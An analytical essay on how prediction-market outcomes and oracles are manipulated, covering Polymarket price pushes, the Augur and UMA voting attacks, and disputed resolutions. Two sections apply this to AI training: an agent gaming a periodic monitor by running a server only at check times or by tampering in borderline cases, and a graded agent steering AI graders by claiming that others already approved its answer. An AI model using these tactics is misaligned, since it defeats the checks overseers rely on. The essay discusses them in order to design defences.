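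The researchers classified about 1,600 windows as manipulated, the tenth with the most unusual last-second order flow. When the late orders went against a side that traders had priced at a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. The researchers identified 821 wallets, or blockchain accounts, as likely manipulators. Over two months, these wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while retail traders lost $7.6 million.

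The evidence from order flow is stronger than the evidence about individual wallets. Dai and colleagues selected the wallets for their profits in the manipulated windows, so some could belong to lucky traders. They point out that the same wallets only broke even in other windows, but lucky traders would have done so too. Large orders move prices whatever their purpose, so the upsets alone don't show intent.

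One innocent explanation is that dealers who had sold the contract were buying Bitcoin to offset their risk. Dai and colleagues reply that such a dealer would buy gradually and would have almost nothing to offset once the result was nearly certain. Their argument is convincing for the upsets but less so for windows priced near even, where a dealer's risk can change sharply in the last few seconds.

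The paper proposes longer contracts and settlement on an average price as remedies. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts used the same settlement rule as its five-minute ones, but order flow before their closes rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. The first version of the paper appeared on June 30, and in August Polymarket began settling on an average, which from August 14 covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. Signs of manipulation then largely disappeared, and traders did not seem to adapt by spreading their pushes over the whole minute.

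### Does moving a price change the record or the world?

Pushing up the price of Bitcoin changes the actual price, if only briefly. The purchases are real, and anyone else who buys in those seconds pays more. Because the contract settles only on the price, this is outcome manipulation by the contract's own terms. But for someone who wants to know whether Bitcoin has become more valuable, the price is evidence of value, and the manipulator has falsified that evidence.

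When choosing a defense, it is more useful to treat a price push as outcome manipulation. A second thermometer can reveal that someone heated the first, but a second exchange won't reveal a price push, because other traders profit from any price gap between exchanges and so quickly close it. Chainlink already combined prices from many exchanges, and the pushes still worked.

Some events are even easier to change than a price. NPR notes that traders bet on which words President Trump will use. A speaker can decide the outcome of such a contract at no cost. Suppose an executive secretly buys 10,000 shares at 20 cents each in a contract that pays if the word "blockchain" comes up on a company call. The shares cost $2,000. If the executive says the word, they pay $10,000, and any recording of the call will be accurate. An executive who bets on No can avoid the word, also at no cost. A friend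 who is allowed to ask a question on the call could do nearly as well by getting the executive to repeat the word.

Peterson and colleagues give a similar example from their own system, Augur, which lets each market's creator appoint someone to report the result within three days. If no report comes, a bond is lost. Suppose traders in another market can bet on whether any reporter will miss the deadline. A reporter who can buy enough cheap Yes shares may gain by not reporting, even though the bond is lost.

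US law requires every listed contract to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues note that staff at the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reaffirmed this for event contracts in a 2026 advisory. A contract on a single spoken word seems unlikely to meet that standard unless the speaker, and anyone who can influence the speaker, is kept from trading.

### When the market's creator owns the source

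Augur lets anyone create a market and choose the source that settles it. Peterson and colleagues describe how a creator they call Serena could abuse this by choosing her own website.

Holders of Augur's token settle each market by staking tokens on the outcome they believe is right, and those who backed the losing outcome forfeit their stakes to the winners. Suppose Serena stakes 10 tokens on outcome A while her website shows B. Honest holders check the website and stake 20 tokens on B, the amount Augur's formula requires to overturn her report. Serena then changes the website to show A. Switching the result back to A takes another 30 tokens. If she stakes them and leaves the website unchanged, A becomes final and she wins the honest holders' 20 tokens.

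She can also let other honest holders supply the 30 tokens and then change the website again. Each further reversal requires twice as many tokens as the one before. Whichever outcome wins, some people who reported exactly what they saw will lose money.

Ignoring the market is risky because if the stakes grow to 2.5% of all tokens, Augur splits into separate versions, one for each outcome, and every holder has to choose between them. Peterson and colleagues instead advise reporters to identify such markets publicly and agree to declare them invalid. All outcomes then pay equally, and the creator loses a bond.

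This remedy can be exploited too. If a market with two outcomes is declared invalid, every share pays 50 cents, whether it traded at 90 cents or 10. A creator could therefore buy shares in the unlikely outcome at 10 cents, misbehave openly until reporters declare the market invalid, and collect five times what they paid. The bond prevents this only if it is larger than the profit.

A contract could state exactly when reporters must read the source. That would stop Serena from changing the answer repeatedly, but she could still choose what the website showed at that time.

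### What the repairs cost

The usual fixes are to consult several sources, wait before giving the reward, average over time, and correct mistakes later. Each works against only some of these attacks.

| Repair | False map edit | Heated thermometer | Bitcoin push | Chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sources | Probably exposes it | Exposes it | Little help | No help |
| Waiting and reading again | Exposes it | Helps if someone investigates | No help | No help |
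| Averaging over time | Helps if it covers several days | Helps | Helps | No help |
| Correcting payouts later | Helps if the money is recoverable | Helps if the money is recoverable | No false record to correct | No false record to correct |

Using several sources can reduce errors. If each of three sources is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But mistakes are often related, for instance when newspapers repeat the same report. Honest sources can also disagree. Two Paris airports can have different highs on the same day, so a contract that uses both needs a rule for combining them, and traders may argue about the rule. Polymarket avoided this problem when it moved to Le Bourget, because it replaced one station with another, but it still relied on a single station.

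ISW removed the false advance within a day, so a rule that paid out only if the map still showed it 24 hours later would have defeated the edit. At an interest rate of 5%, locking up $1.3 million for a day costs less than $180. But a day's wait makes no sense for a five-minute contract, and it can make pressure on people worse by giving traders more time to threaten a witness. Fabian's report appeared on March 10, and the threats were still arriving on March 15.

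Bets on a daily high are especially vulnerable to tampering because one false reading can decide them. Suppose someone makes a sensor read 5 degrees too high for 12 minutes. The day's maximum may rise by several degrees, but the average for the whole day rises by only 0.04 degrees. However, somebody insuring against extreme heat needs to know the maximum. A compromise is to use the average temperature of the warmest hour. The same tampering would raise an hour's average by 1 degree. On the evening of April 15, that would probably have left it below the average for the warmest hour of the afternoon.

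Correcting a mistake later requires someone to notice it and get the money back. Peterson and colleagues explain that Augur can't simply undo trades, because it no longer controls the money and shares. A market could instead wait to pay out until the source publishes its final, checked figures.

None of these repairs compensates the source. Météo-France and ISW had to deal with tampering that other people's bets encouraged. A contract's author can name a source without asking it or paying for its security. A source can stop publishing, but then the public loses the information. In the 1920s there was talk in New Orleans of newspapers suspending weather data for a month to discourage gamblers. The head of the Weather Bureau said the Bureau could not very well withhold such important information.

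### An agent with one sensor

None of these cases involved an AI system in training, so we can only infer what an agent would learn from a reward based on one log or sensor. It might learn something less obvious than falsifying the log.

Suppose a monitor contacts the server from the earlier example every hour on the hour, and the agent's reward depends on how often the server answers. An agent that ran the server for only one minute around each check would get a perfect log in which every entry was true, even though the server was down more than 98% of the time. The agent wouldn't need to know the schedule, because training can reinforce a pattern that began by chance. As with a Bitcoin push, the agent would change the world only when the reward depended on it, so protecting the log from edits would not help. Checking at random times would help, because the server would then answer only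 about as often as it was running.

If tampering has some downside for the agent, training could also concentrate it in borderline cases, like the cars just below the pass mark in the emissions example. Suppose 6% of cases are borderline and the agent tampers with all of them. An auditor who checked 20 random cases would have a 29% chance of finding no tampering, so it would be better to check the cases that only just passed.

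If a person writes the log, an agent with access to email could try to influence that person. Fabian's first messages were polite requests for a correction, not threats, and an agent might learn to send similar requests because they sometimes work.

Training also lacks a safeguard that markets have. When a market resolves wrongly, somebody loses money and has a reason to object. In the Paris case, traders were among those who questioned the readings. When a faulty sensor gives an agent an undeserved reward, no trader has lost a bet, and the developer sees a higher score.

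## What happens when token holders vote on the outcome?

When a contract names one source, anyone who can tamper with that source can change the result. A vote spreads the decision over many people, who can each consult whatever evidence they like. But it is hard to pay voters to be honest, because a program on a blockchain can't look up the right answer. Instead, it can pay them for agreeing with one another.

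### The truth as a meeting point

Buterin (2014), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, used a puzzle in *SchellingCoin* to explain why this might work. Guards put two prisoners in separate rooms, give them the same list of eight numbers, and free them only if both pick the same one. Random guesses would match one time in eight. But one of the numbers is 100000, and most people pick it because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to notice it too. An answer like this is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Buterin argued that the truth is the strongest Schelling point, because people who each check the temperature in Berlin will report the same figure without having to agree on it first, as liars would.

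In Buterin's scheme, voters first submit a scrambled version of their answer, which nobody can read but anyone can later check against the original. Once all the scrambled answers are in, voters reveal the real ones. The program sorts these and pays the voters whose answers fall in the middle half.

Buterin saw several weaknesses. Anyone with more than half the votes could dictate the answer. Someone with 49% could announce a false answer in advance, and others might follow for fear of ending up in the minority. In theory, even a voter with 1% could succeed by offering a tiny bonus to everyone who joined in, but Buterin thought it absurd to expect this in practice. Voters who had bet on a price could also shift the price they reported slightly in their own favor. To prevent this, a contract could specify the last price on a named exchange at a set time, but the vote would then depend on a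 single source again. The contract could instead round the price.

### A bribe that costs nothing

Ten months later, *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) described a more serious problem that Andrew Miller had discovered. P is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose 101 people vote on whether an event happened, and it did not. Each person who votes with the majority earns $10. An attacker who wants Yes to win publicly promises that if No wins, they will pay $11 to everyone who voted Yes. If Yes wins, the attacker pays nothing.

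| How most others vote | Payment for voting No | Payment for voting Yes, no bribe | Payment for voting Yes, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| Yes | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Without the bribe, voters earn the most by voting as they expect others to, so honest voting can sustain itself. The bribe makes Yes pay more in both rows, so even a voter who is certain the attack will fail earns an extra dollar by joining it. If everyone reasons this way, Yes wins and the attacker owes nothing.

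The attacker must convince voters that the money exists, for instance by locking it in a blockchain contract. Locking up $550 is enough, because at most 50 people can vote Yes while No wins. Buterin prefers to fix this by making voters put down a deposit and lose more of it the closer the vote is. If each voter could lose a $1,000 deposit by ending up in the minority, the bribe would have to exceed $1,010, and the attacker would need to lock up about $50,000. A successful attack would still cost nothing, but fewer people could afford to attempt one.

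Voters could also try to exploit the attacker. If 51 of them vote No and 50 vote Yes, No wins, and the group collects both the rewards and the bribes. Buterin doubted this would last, because anyone who gains by voting Yes some of the time gains more by voting Yes every time.

The argument depends on voters caring only about the payments in the table. Buterin pointed out that a similar bribe should work on the people who run Bitcoin's network, yet Bitcoin had survived, perhaps because attackers could not be sure that enough participants were selfish. Voters who own the system's tokens also have a reason to protect its reputation. But a small holder's vote almost never changes the result, so taking the extra dollar hardly lowers the value of their own tokens.

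### How UMA settles a dispute

Polymarket's oracle, UMA, holds a vote only after a disagreement. According to Polymarket's *UMA Oracle*, a user proposes an answer and posts a $750 bond. If nobody challenges the answer, the proposer gets the bond back plus a $2 reward. If challengers catch every mistake, a proposer has to be right more than 99.7% of the time to make money.

Anyone who disagrees with the answer can challenge it during a set period by posting a bond too, and a successful challenger receives part of the proposer's bond. UMA says it settles 99.8% of requests without a vote. On Polymarket, a first challenge can reset the question so that someone proposes a new answer (Nechepurenko, 2026, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*). A later challenge can send the question to UMA's token holders.

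Before voting, holders must stake their tokens by locking them in UMA's contract. They have 24 hours to submit secret votes and another 24 hours to reveal them. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the voting system introduced in 2023, lists two conditions for a result. At least 5 million tokens must take part, and 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer. Otherwise the question moves to another round, and after four such delays UMA can delete it.

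When the system launched, UMA's slashing rule took 0.1% of the stake of everyone who missed a vote or voted against the result, and gave it to those who voted with the result. A holder with $1 million staked would lose $1,000. UMA chose the rate so that someone who never voted, or always voted against the result, would lose about as much as they earned from staking. That is a reasonable way to discourage laziness, but it gives little protection against bribery. Buterin's repair depends on voters risking a large deposit, and UMA's voters risk only a thousandth of theirs on each vote.

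Secret voting also gives only limited protection. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* explains that secrecy keeps voters from seeing one another's choices, so each has to decide independently. This prevents last-minute copying, but voters can still announce their intentions, and the FAQ directs them to chat channels where they discuss disputes at length. A briber can also wait to pay until the votes become public.

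UMA relies more on the price of its token. To control 65% of the stake, an attacker has to own many tokens or bribe people who do, and those tokens should lose value once everyone sees that the oracle reported a false outcome. Holders have to wait a week to withdraw their stake, so they can't sell before the price reacts. According to an older UMA page, the aim was to make 51% of the tokens cost more than an attacker could gain.

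The purchase price overstates the cost of an attack, however, because the attacker still owns the tokens afterwards. Someone who buys $10 million of tokens and makes $3 million from a false result profits if the tokens lose less than 30% of their value. UMA has traditionally assumed that the tokens would lose all their value, but it concedes in its FAQ that this is "probably not entirely true".

### Augur's last resort

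Augur, the older system, lets traders escape from a dishonest majority. When a dispute grows large enough, Augur splits into a separate copy for each outcome. Token holders choose a copy and can't move their tokens afterwards. Peterson and colleagues explain that the disputed market pays out according to the copy that has attracted the most tokens when the count closes, after at most 60 days. Holders can still choose a copy after that, but their tokens no longer affect the payout.

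The losing copies continue to exist, and traders can use whichever copy they trust. Peterson and colleagues expect nobody to bet in a copy whose voters have just lied. Without bets, token holders earn no fees, so tokens in that copy should become worthless, and attackers can lose their investment even if they win the vote.

The attack is unprofitable only if that loss exceeds what the attacker could take. Suppose traders have $10 million in unsettled Augur markets and another $5 million in outside bets that copy Augur's results. An attacker who controlled the results could take at most $15 million. If honest holders move 20% of all tokens to the true copy, the attacker has to move at least as many to a false one. The attack loses money if the attacker's tokens were worth more than $15 million before the move, which requires all of Augur's tokens together to be worth more than $75 million.

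That is 7.5 times the money in Augur's own markets, the ratio Peterson and colleagues derive from the same assumptions. If tokens in the false copy kept half their value, the ratio would be 15. If more than half of all tokens moved to the true copy, the attack would be impossible, because the attacker couldn't obtain enough tokens to win.

Augur can raise its fees to push up the value of its token when this ratio gets too low. But nobody can measure the outside bets, so nobody can be sure the system is safe. A split also prevents every other unsettled market from paying out for up to 60 days. Peterson and colleagues therefore hope that the threat of a split will be enough to deter false answers. Anyone who overturns a false answer earns 50% on their stake, so false answers should rarely survive long enough to cause a split.

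UMA's voters don't face this threat. If 65% of the stake backs a false answer, that answer determines the payout, and there is no other copy of the market that pays the traders who lost.

### The mineral-deal market

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market called "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" The deal would have given the United States access to Ukrainian minerals, and the market attracted about $7 million in trading. Negotiations were under way, but nobody had signed anything when someone proposed resolving the market as Yes. Someone else challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters upheld it.

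The market's implied chance of a Yes rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025). Polymarket finalized the result on March 25. A trader who bought Yes shares at 9 cents received about 11 times what they paid.

Polymarket had told traders that a Yes was premature because there was no agreement yet. On Discord, it acknowledged that the market had resolved against "our clarification". It called the situation unprecedented and promised to work with UMA to prevent a repeat, but refused refunds, saying this "wasn't a market failure" (quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). CoinDesk (2025) reported that Polymarket stood by UMA's voting process while asking users how to avoid such problems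 in future.

Press reports disagree about who swung the vote. In the widely repeated version, one large holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, or 25% of the votes. ForkLog reproduces the post by the news account Wu Blockchain that made this claim, and CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* also attributes it to Wu Blockchain. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) instead names a single wallet, BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and was one of the five largest stakers.

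Both versions could be true. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the votes, voters cast about 20 million in total, and BornTooLate.eth's 1.3 million were about 6.5% of them. That account could have been one of the three, with the other two holding about 3.7 million between them. But none of these reports shows that one person owned all three, so the 1.3 million figure, which CoinDesk took from blockchain records, is better supported.

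Neither holding was large enough to decide the vote. Under UMA's 65% rule, a Yes needed at least 13 million of those 20 million tokens, so even a holder with 5 million needed 8 million more from other people or other accounts.

This lends some support to UMA's defenders, who told CoinDesk that there had been no attack and that the oracle had worked as intended. CoinDesk replaced a headline about a "governance attack" with one about a clash between communities, although its article still describes an attack. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket*, an anonymous article, reports one user's claim that the real cause was negligence and that Polymarket published its clarification only after everyone had submitted their secret votes. If so, voters could no longer take it into account. The claim has weak support, though, and voters could have found out without the clarification that there was no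 signed deal.

Some voters may also have expected Yes to win and voted with it to avoid a penalty. Rahman and colleagues cite this market when discussing voters' fear of supporting the truth once large holders have visibly backed a false answer. UMA hides votes until the reveal, so a large holder would have had to make their intentions known another way. There is no public evidence of what the other voters were thinking.

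The known profits also make a simple plot less likely. CoinDesk found that the largest winner made about $55,000 and the largest loser lost about $73,000. The owner of BornTooLate.eth had started buying tokens more than a year earlier, and CoinDesk estimated that they would have cost over $2 million. If the token's price had fallen 3%, the owner would have lost more than the largest winner gained. However, somebody could have spread winning bets across many accounts.

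During a later dispute, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that token holders have a strong incentive to be accurate because a manipulated system would make their tokens worthless. The mineral-deal vote is evidence against relying on this incentive. Voters approved an answer that Polymarket itself considered premature. Whether or not anyone planned that result, the token did not become worthless, and its holders continued to settle Polymarket's disputes.

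### Who holds the votes

When Rahman and colleagues wrote their survey, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to settle any disputed question however their owners chose. The top five could not settle a question alone, but they could prevent any answer from reaching the required 65%.

Control may be more concentrated than these figures suggest, because one person can own several wallets, or less concentrated, because one wallet can hold tokens for many people.

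Concentrated ownership gives large holders more reason to refuse a small bribe than someone who owns almost no tokens, because a holder with a tenth of the tokens bears a tenth of any fall in their total value. But it also makes collusion easier, because a dozen people can reach a private agreement more readily than thousands can. If a successful attack lowers the token's price, buying enough votes for the next attack becomes cheaper.

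Rahman and colleagues suggest drawing voters at random for each question, with larger panels and higher fees on appeal. Because of the random draw, an attacker would not know in advance whom to bribe. Random selection helps less when a few holders own most of the tokens, because a draw weighted by tokens would keep selecting them.

### How much stake is enough?

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, start from the mineral-deal market and ask how much money voters would have to risk for an attack to be unprofitable. Let π be the most that anyone could gain from a false result, α the share of the votes needed to win, and W the total stake that voters commit to the question. A successful attacker controls at least αW. If the attacker loses all of that stake afterwards, the attack doesn't pay as long as αW is at least π, or

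W ≥ π/α.

If attackers stand to gain $1 million and need 65% of the stake to win, voters must commit about $1.54 million in total. The attackers then have to stake at least $1 million to win, and they lose all of it.

Using the same stake for several questions weakens this protection. If $1.54 million backs two such markets at once, attackers with $1 million of stake can corrupt both, gain $2 million and lose only $1 million. Liu and colleagues therefore also limit how much security each voter's stake can provide across all the markets it backs. In this example, the two markets together need about $3.08 million of stake.

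The formula also assumes that attackers are certain to lose their stake. If the chance were only 80%, the $1 million market would need about $1.92 million.

UMA does not meet the condition even when its voters have staked enough, because its slashing rule punishes whoever loses the vote. If attackers with 65% of a $1.54 million stake won with a false answer, they would lose nothing, and the honest minority would pay them 0.1% of its stake, or about $540.

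Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, using the money in open bets at the time of the challenge as their estimate of π. In 24 of them, the required stake was more than UMA's voters had available in total. This may understate the problem, because the estimate leaves out bets on other platforms that follow Polymarket's results. Peterson and colleagues had the same difficulty calculating what an attacker of Augur could gain.

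### Punishing a corrupt majority

Liu and colleagues propose adding a trusted reviewer who can punish a majority that votes for a false answer. The system would first estimate the possible gain and announce a reward for voters. It would hold a vote only if voters committed enough stake. The result would determine the payout immediately, but the winning side's stake would stay locked for a further period while anyone could post a bond and appeal to the reviewer. If the reviewer found that the majority had been wrong, those voters would lose their stake, and the money would go to traders harmed by the decision.

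The reviewer would not reverse the payout, so winners could spend their money at once, even if the answer was false. If voters had committed the required amount, the confiscated stake would be at least as large as the estimated gain, so it should be enough to compensate the losers. In the mineral-deal market, Polymarket considered the result premature but gave no refunds. Under this proposal, traders who held No shares could have appealed and received compensation from the stakes of voters who chose Yes.

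Voters also need to be paid for checking the evidence. Liu and colleagues favor a fixed reward for each market, split among voters in proportion to their stakes. If a market needs $100,000 of stake and checking the answer costs each voter $4, a $4 reward is enough for a single voter who stakes the full $100,000. Ten voters staking $10,000 each would need a $40 reward, since each gets only a tenth of it.

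The researchers simulated the cost using records of past disputes and UMA's actual distribution of stakes. They tried three average costs of checking an answer: $0.20 for an AI-assisted check, $1 for a short human check and $4 for a longer one. For 99% of the markets that had enough stake, the necessary rewards were at most about $20, $120 and $480 respectively. One forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these amounts.

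These low figures depend partly on UMA's concentrated ownership, because one or a few large holders could often supply all the stake a market needed. A single voter might then decide the result. This is acceptable in the model because the reviewer can confiscate the voter's stake, but honest voting therefore depends on the reviewer rather than on the number of voters.

The simulation also leaves out costs that could be larger than the rewards. Liu and colleagues use a 48-hour lock as their reference, but don't count the interest voters give up. At 5% a year, locking up $1.54 million for that long costs about $420. Honest voters could also lose their stake to a reviewer's mistake. If the reviewer wrongly confiscated the whole stake in one such market out of every thousand, the average loss would be about $1,540 per market. UMA's current voters risk only 0.1% of their stake on each vote, so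 they might not take part on these terms.

The security proof assumes that someone appeals against every manipulated result and that the reviewer always decides correctly. It also assumes that each market has a correct answer and that voters find it from public evidence before they vote. Liu and colleagues exclude markets with ambiguous wording, such as one about whether a jacket worn by President Zelensky of Ukraine counted as a suit. When there is no agreed answer, the reviewer would confiscate money from people for interpreting the wording differently.

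Even with a reliable reviewer, holding a vote first takes less work than having the reviewer decide every dispute. More than half of the disputes in the historical data were over answers proposed too early, which voters can handle without expert help. The reviewer would look only at cases that somebody was willing to risk money to appeal.

### Limiting who can propose an answer

UMA has taken a different precaution by restricting who can propose answers. Nechepurenko describes a newer version of its oracle that can limit proposals to approved accounts and has a default list of them, but cautions that the existence of a list today doesn't prove that UMA enforced it for any particular market in the past.

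A list of careful proposers should reduce premature answers. It might have prevented the mineral-deal vote, which began when somebody proposed Yes without a signed deal. But it leaves the distribution of votes unchanged, so the 13 largest wallets have as much power as before over any question that goes to a vote. It also requires more trust in whoever manages the list, and Buterin's scheme was meant to avoid trusting a central party.

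### AI graders that learn to agree

A developer without an answer key might use several AI graders and reward each one for agreeing with the others. None of the evidence above comes from AI graders, so applying it to them is an inference. Like token holders, they would have an incentive to match each other's answers, but they might be less likely than token holders to converge on the truth.

Suppose two graders mark each answer right or wrong. If both check the work carefully and each is right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, they agree on 68% of answers. If both mark long answers right and short ones wrong, they agree every time. A reward for agreement would favor judging by length, even if length predicted correctness only 60% of the time. Graders built from the same model may share such habits from the start. Hiding their verdicts from one another wouldn't prevent this, because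 they wouldn't need to communicate to agree.

The agent whose work they are grading could also create a meeting point by claiming in its answer that other reviewers have already approved it. Every grader would read the same claim, and a grader that expected the others to believe it would earn more by approving the answer too. This would resemble the P + epsilon attack, except that the agent wouldn't need any money.

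The closest equivalent to Liu and colleagues' reviewer is an audit that scores some verdicts against known answers. In the example, a careful grader whose partner judges by length would agree with that partner only 56% of the time. If audited verdicts counted the same as the rest, the developer would have to audit more than 69% of them before careful work was rewarded more than judging by length. If audited verdicts counted ten times as much, 18% would be enough. The developer would need a source of correct answers other than the graders, and the graders must not be able to tell which cases are audited.

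## Who decides when the wording is in dispute?

Audits and votes can check an answer only if people agree on what the question means. Some of the largest disputes on Polymarket have been about the wording of the contract. Traders on both sides had seen the same photographs or read the same memorandum but disagreed about whether that evidence fit a word such as "suit" or "permanent".

### How common disputes are

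Most proposed answers go unchallenged. Nechepurenko examined blockchain records of Polymarket questions up to November 30, 2025, and found 159,447 proposed answers and 1,604 disputes, a rate of about 1%. The rate was 2.6% under an older version of the software that links Polymarket to UMA's oracle, and 0.3% under the newest version, which can restrict who proposes answers. The restriction may have reduced disputes, but the two versions also handled different questions.

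Disputes delay payment. For undisputed answers, the median wait for settlement was ten minutes or less after the challenge period ended. When someone disputed a question a second time, the median wait was about three to four days.

Disputes also involve a lot of money. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found 558 disputed events among about 140,600 in Polymarket's public data in October 2025. The disputed events had a combined trading volume of $972 million, about a quarter of it from one market on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit. Nechepurenko's count is higher partly because it includes 253 disputes over questions that the oracle had already reset once. The two studies also used different records.

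Many disputes have little to do with wording. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes held before June 2026. In 1,792 of them, or 54%, voters decided that someone had proposed an answer too early. They chose Yes in 823, No in 640 and Unknown in the other 68. On Polymarket, Unknown pays both sides equally. Some of the "too early" verdicts may reflect disagreements about meaning. A proposal that two countries have made peace is premature if "peace" requires a signed treaty, but not if an announcement is enough.

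Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict from a market's rules alone whether somebody would dispute it. They gave each model twelve examples and then 1,098 other markets, half of them disputed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o only 40%. Claude flagged about a third of the disputed markets and about a fifth of the others. Traders disputed about one market in 250 across the whole site, so at these rates, fewer than one in a hundred of the markets Claude flagged there would be disputed.

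Wen and colleagues conclude that unclear wording is not decisive and that disputes come mainly from outside events, such as conflicting news reports. The test is too weak to show this. If about half of all disputes are over early proposals, a model that sees only the rules will miss many disputes, however well it spots ambiguity. A word can also seem clear until something happens that only partly fits it.

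### Zelensky's suit

Zelensky wore military-style clothing even to formal events, to show solidarity with Ukraine's soldiers, and traders bet on when he would stop. One contract paid Yes if he appeared in a suit in a photograph or video taken and released between May 22 and June 30, 2025. It named "a consensus of credible reporting" as its source. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rules and puts the trading volume at $242.2 million.

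On June 24, Zelensky attended a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, collared shirt and trousers, with no tie. Protos noted in *Polymarket suitgate* that the jacket and trousers seemed to be made of the same fabric. Most media outlets that covered the event called the outfit a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. Traders who had bet on Yes argued that this settled the bet, because the contract depended on the media's view, not the voters'. Even a community-run Polymarket account had posted that the president was in a suit, 404 Media reported in *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*.

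Traders on the other side said that the jacket was more stylized than a normal suit jacket. They also had a precedent, because UMA's voters had already decided that a similar outfit from May was not a suit. Traders who can't rely on past rulings don't know what they are buying. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* cites a menswear expert, interviewed by Wired, who said the outfit met the technical definition but "most people would not think of that as a suit".

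UMA's voters chose No. The wording favored Yes, because voters were supposed to follow the press and most of the press had called the outfit a suit. But the word "consensus" left some room for No, and a reporter who mentions a suit in passing may not have thought about the definition.

Critics worried that large token holders might have colluded to win their own bets. The ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens used in an average vote, but The Defiant reported no proof of manipulation, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur said there was no evidence of it.

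Other contracts about Zelensky's clothes had slightly different terms. The market-data site Struct lists one that ended on March 7, 2025 and named images as its source, so whoever resolved it had to judge the clothes rather than the press coverage. A later contract, shown in Orrery's *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?*, required a "Western-style suit and tie". This made it clear that he needed a tie, but traders could still argue about what counted as Western.

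### Strategy's Bitcoin sale

The suit contract explicitly required the images to be both taken and released by the deadline. In June 2026, traders argued over whether a similar requirement should apply to a company's sale of Bitcoin.

A prediction market asked whether Strategy, an American firm known for its large Bitcoin holdings, would sell any Bitcoin before May 31. Strategy sold some in May but disclosed this in a regulatory filing only after the deadline. UMA's voters settled the market as No, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

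The argument for Yes is that the question was about a sale, the sale happened in time, and the evidence came from the seller. The best argument for No is that a market has to close at some point. If evidence can arrive at any time, a company might reveal a sale a year later, and traders who bet on No could never be sure they had won.

However, if only sales disclosed by the deadline count, the company can decide the outcome by choosing when to file. A contract can avoid both problems by setting separate dates for the event and the evidence. For example, it could cover sales up to May 31, accept disclosures until June 30 and pay nobody before then.

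The Block describes objections to how voters read the question but reports no evidence that anyone rigged the vote. Traders later sued Polymarket over the ruling, according to the title of a July 2026 news report cited by Liu and colleagues.

### The permanent peace deal

By June 15, 2026, traders had put $345 million into Polymarket contracts on a peace deal between the United States and Iran, each with a different deadline (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The two countries had just announced a memorandum of understanding, and the dispute centered on the contract that expired that day.

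The rules required a "permanent peace deal", which had to state explicitly that military hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. Temporary agreements did not count. For the June 15 contract, the two governments also had to officially sign the agreement or publicly confirm that they had signed it, according to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*.

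Traders on both sides could quote the memorandum in their favor. It declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations", which is close to the contract's wording. But it also committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days, and left Iran's nuclear program and the sanctions on the country unsettled. Traders who had bet on No saw it as plainly an interim agreement, because a final one still had to follow.

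On June 17, President Trump told reporters that the document was only a memorandum and that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them". This supported the No side's reading, but he said it after the deadline. A Yes trader could also reply that the remark showed what Trump might do next, not what the document said.

The date was also in dispute. On June 14, Trump wrote that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalized the memorandum. But a document can be finalized before it is signed, and video shows Trump signing this one on June 17. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* says the countries signed on June 14 but also reports the critics' view that no formal signing took place before June 17. The No side therefore had a stronger argument about the date than about the word "permanent".

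UMA's voters chose Yes. More than 99% of the voting power had backed that answer by the morning of June 17, while voting was still under way. Total volume across all deadlines had reached $479 million by the time Calcalist reported on the losing traders' complaints.

One of those traders, Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, calculated that the seven largest holders had cast 50.3% of the votes, all for Yes. Ynet's fuller version of the Calcalist report says those seven effectively decided the vote, although 565 people took part. The figures don't support this, because if 99% of the votes were for Yes, then so were about 98% of the votes cast by everyone else. The seven also had too few tokens to meet UMA's 65% requirement by themselves. But the near-unanimous vote is weak evidence that Yes was right, because UMA rewards voters for agreeing with the majority.

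Aganihu also linked at least three accounts that had bet on Yes to votes for Yes. This would be a conflict of interest, and UMA has no way to prevent it. Trading stayed open during the dispute (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*), so a voter could buy shares after learning there would be a vote. But manipulation remains an allegation. The links come from a trader who lost money, and three accounts are unlikely to have changed a result this lopsided.

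### Clarifying the rules after trading starts

A question's creator can try to prevent disputes over its wording by adding a clarification. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications, affecting 1,350 of about 185,550 questions, or 0.7%.

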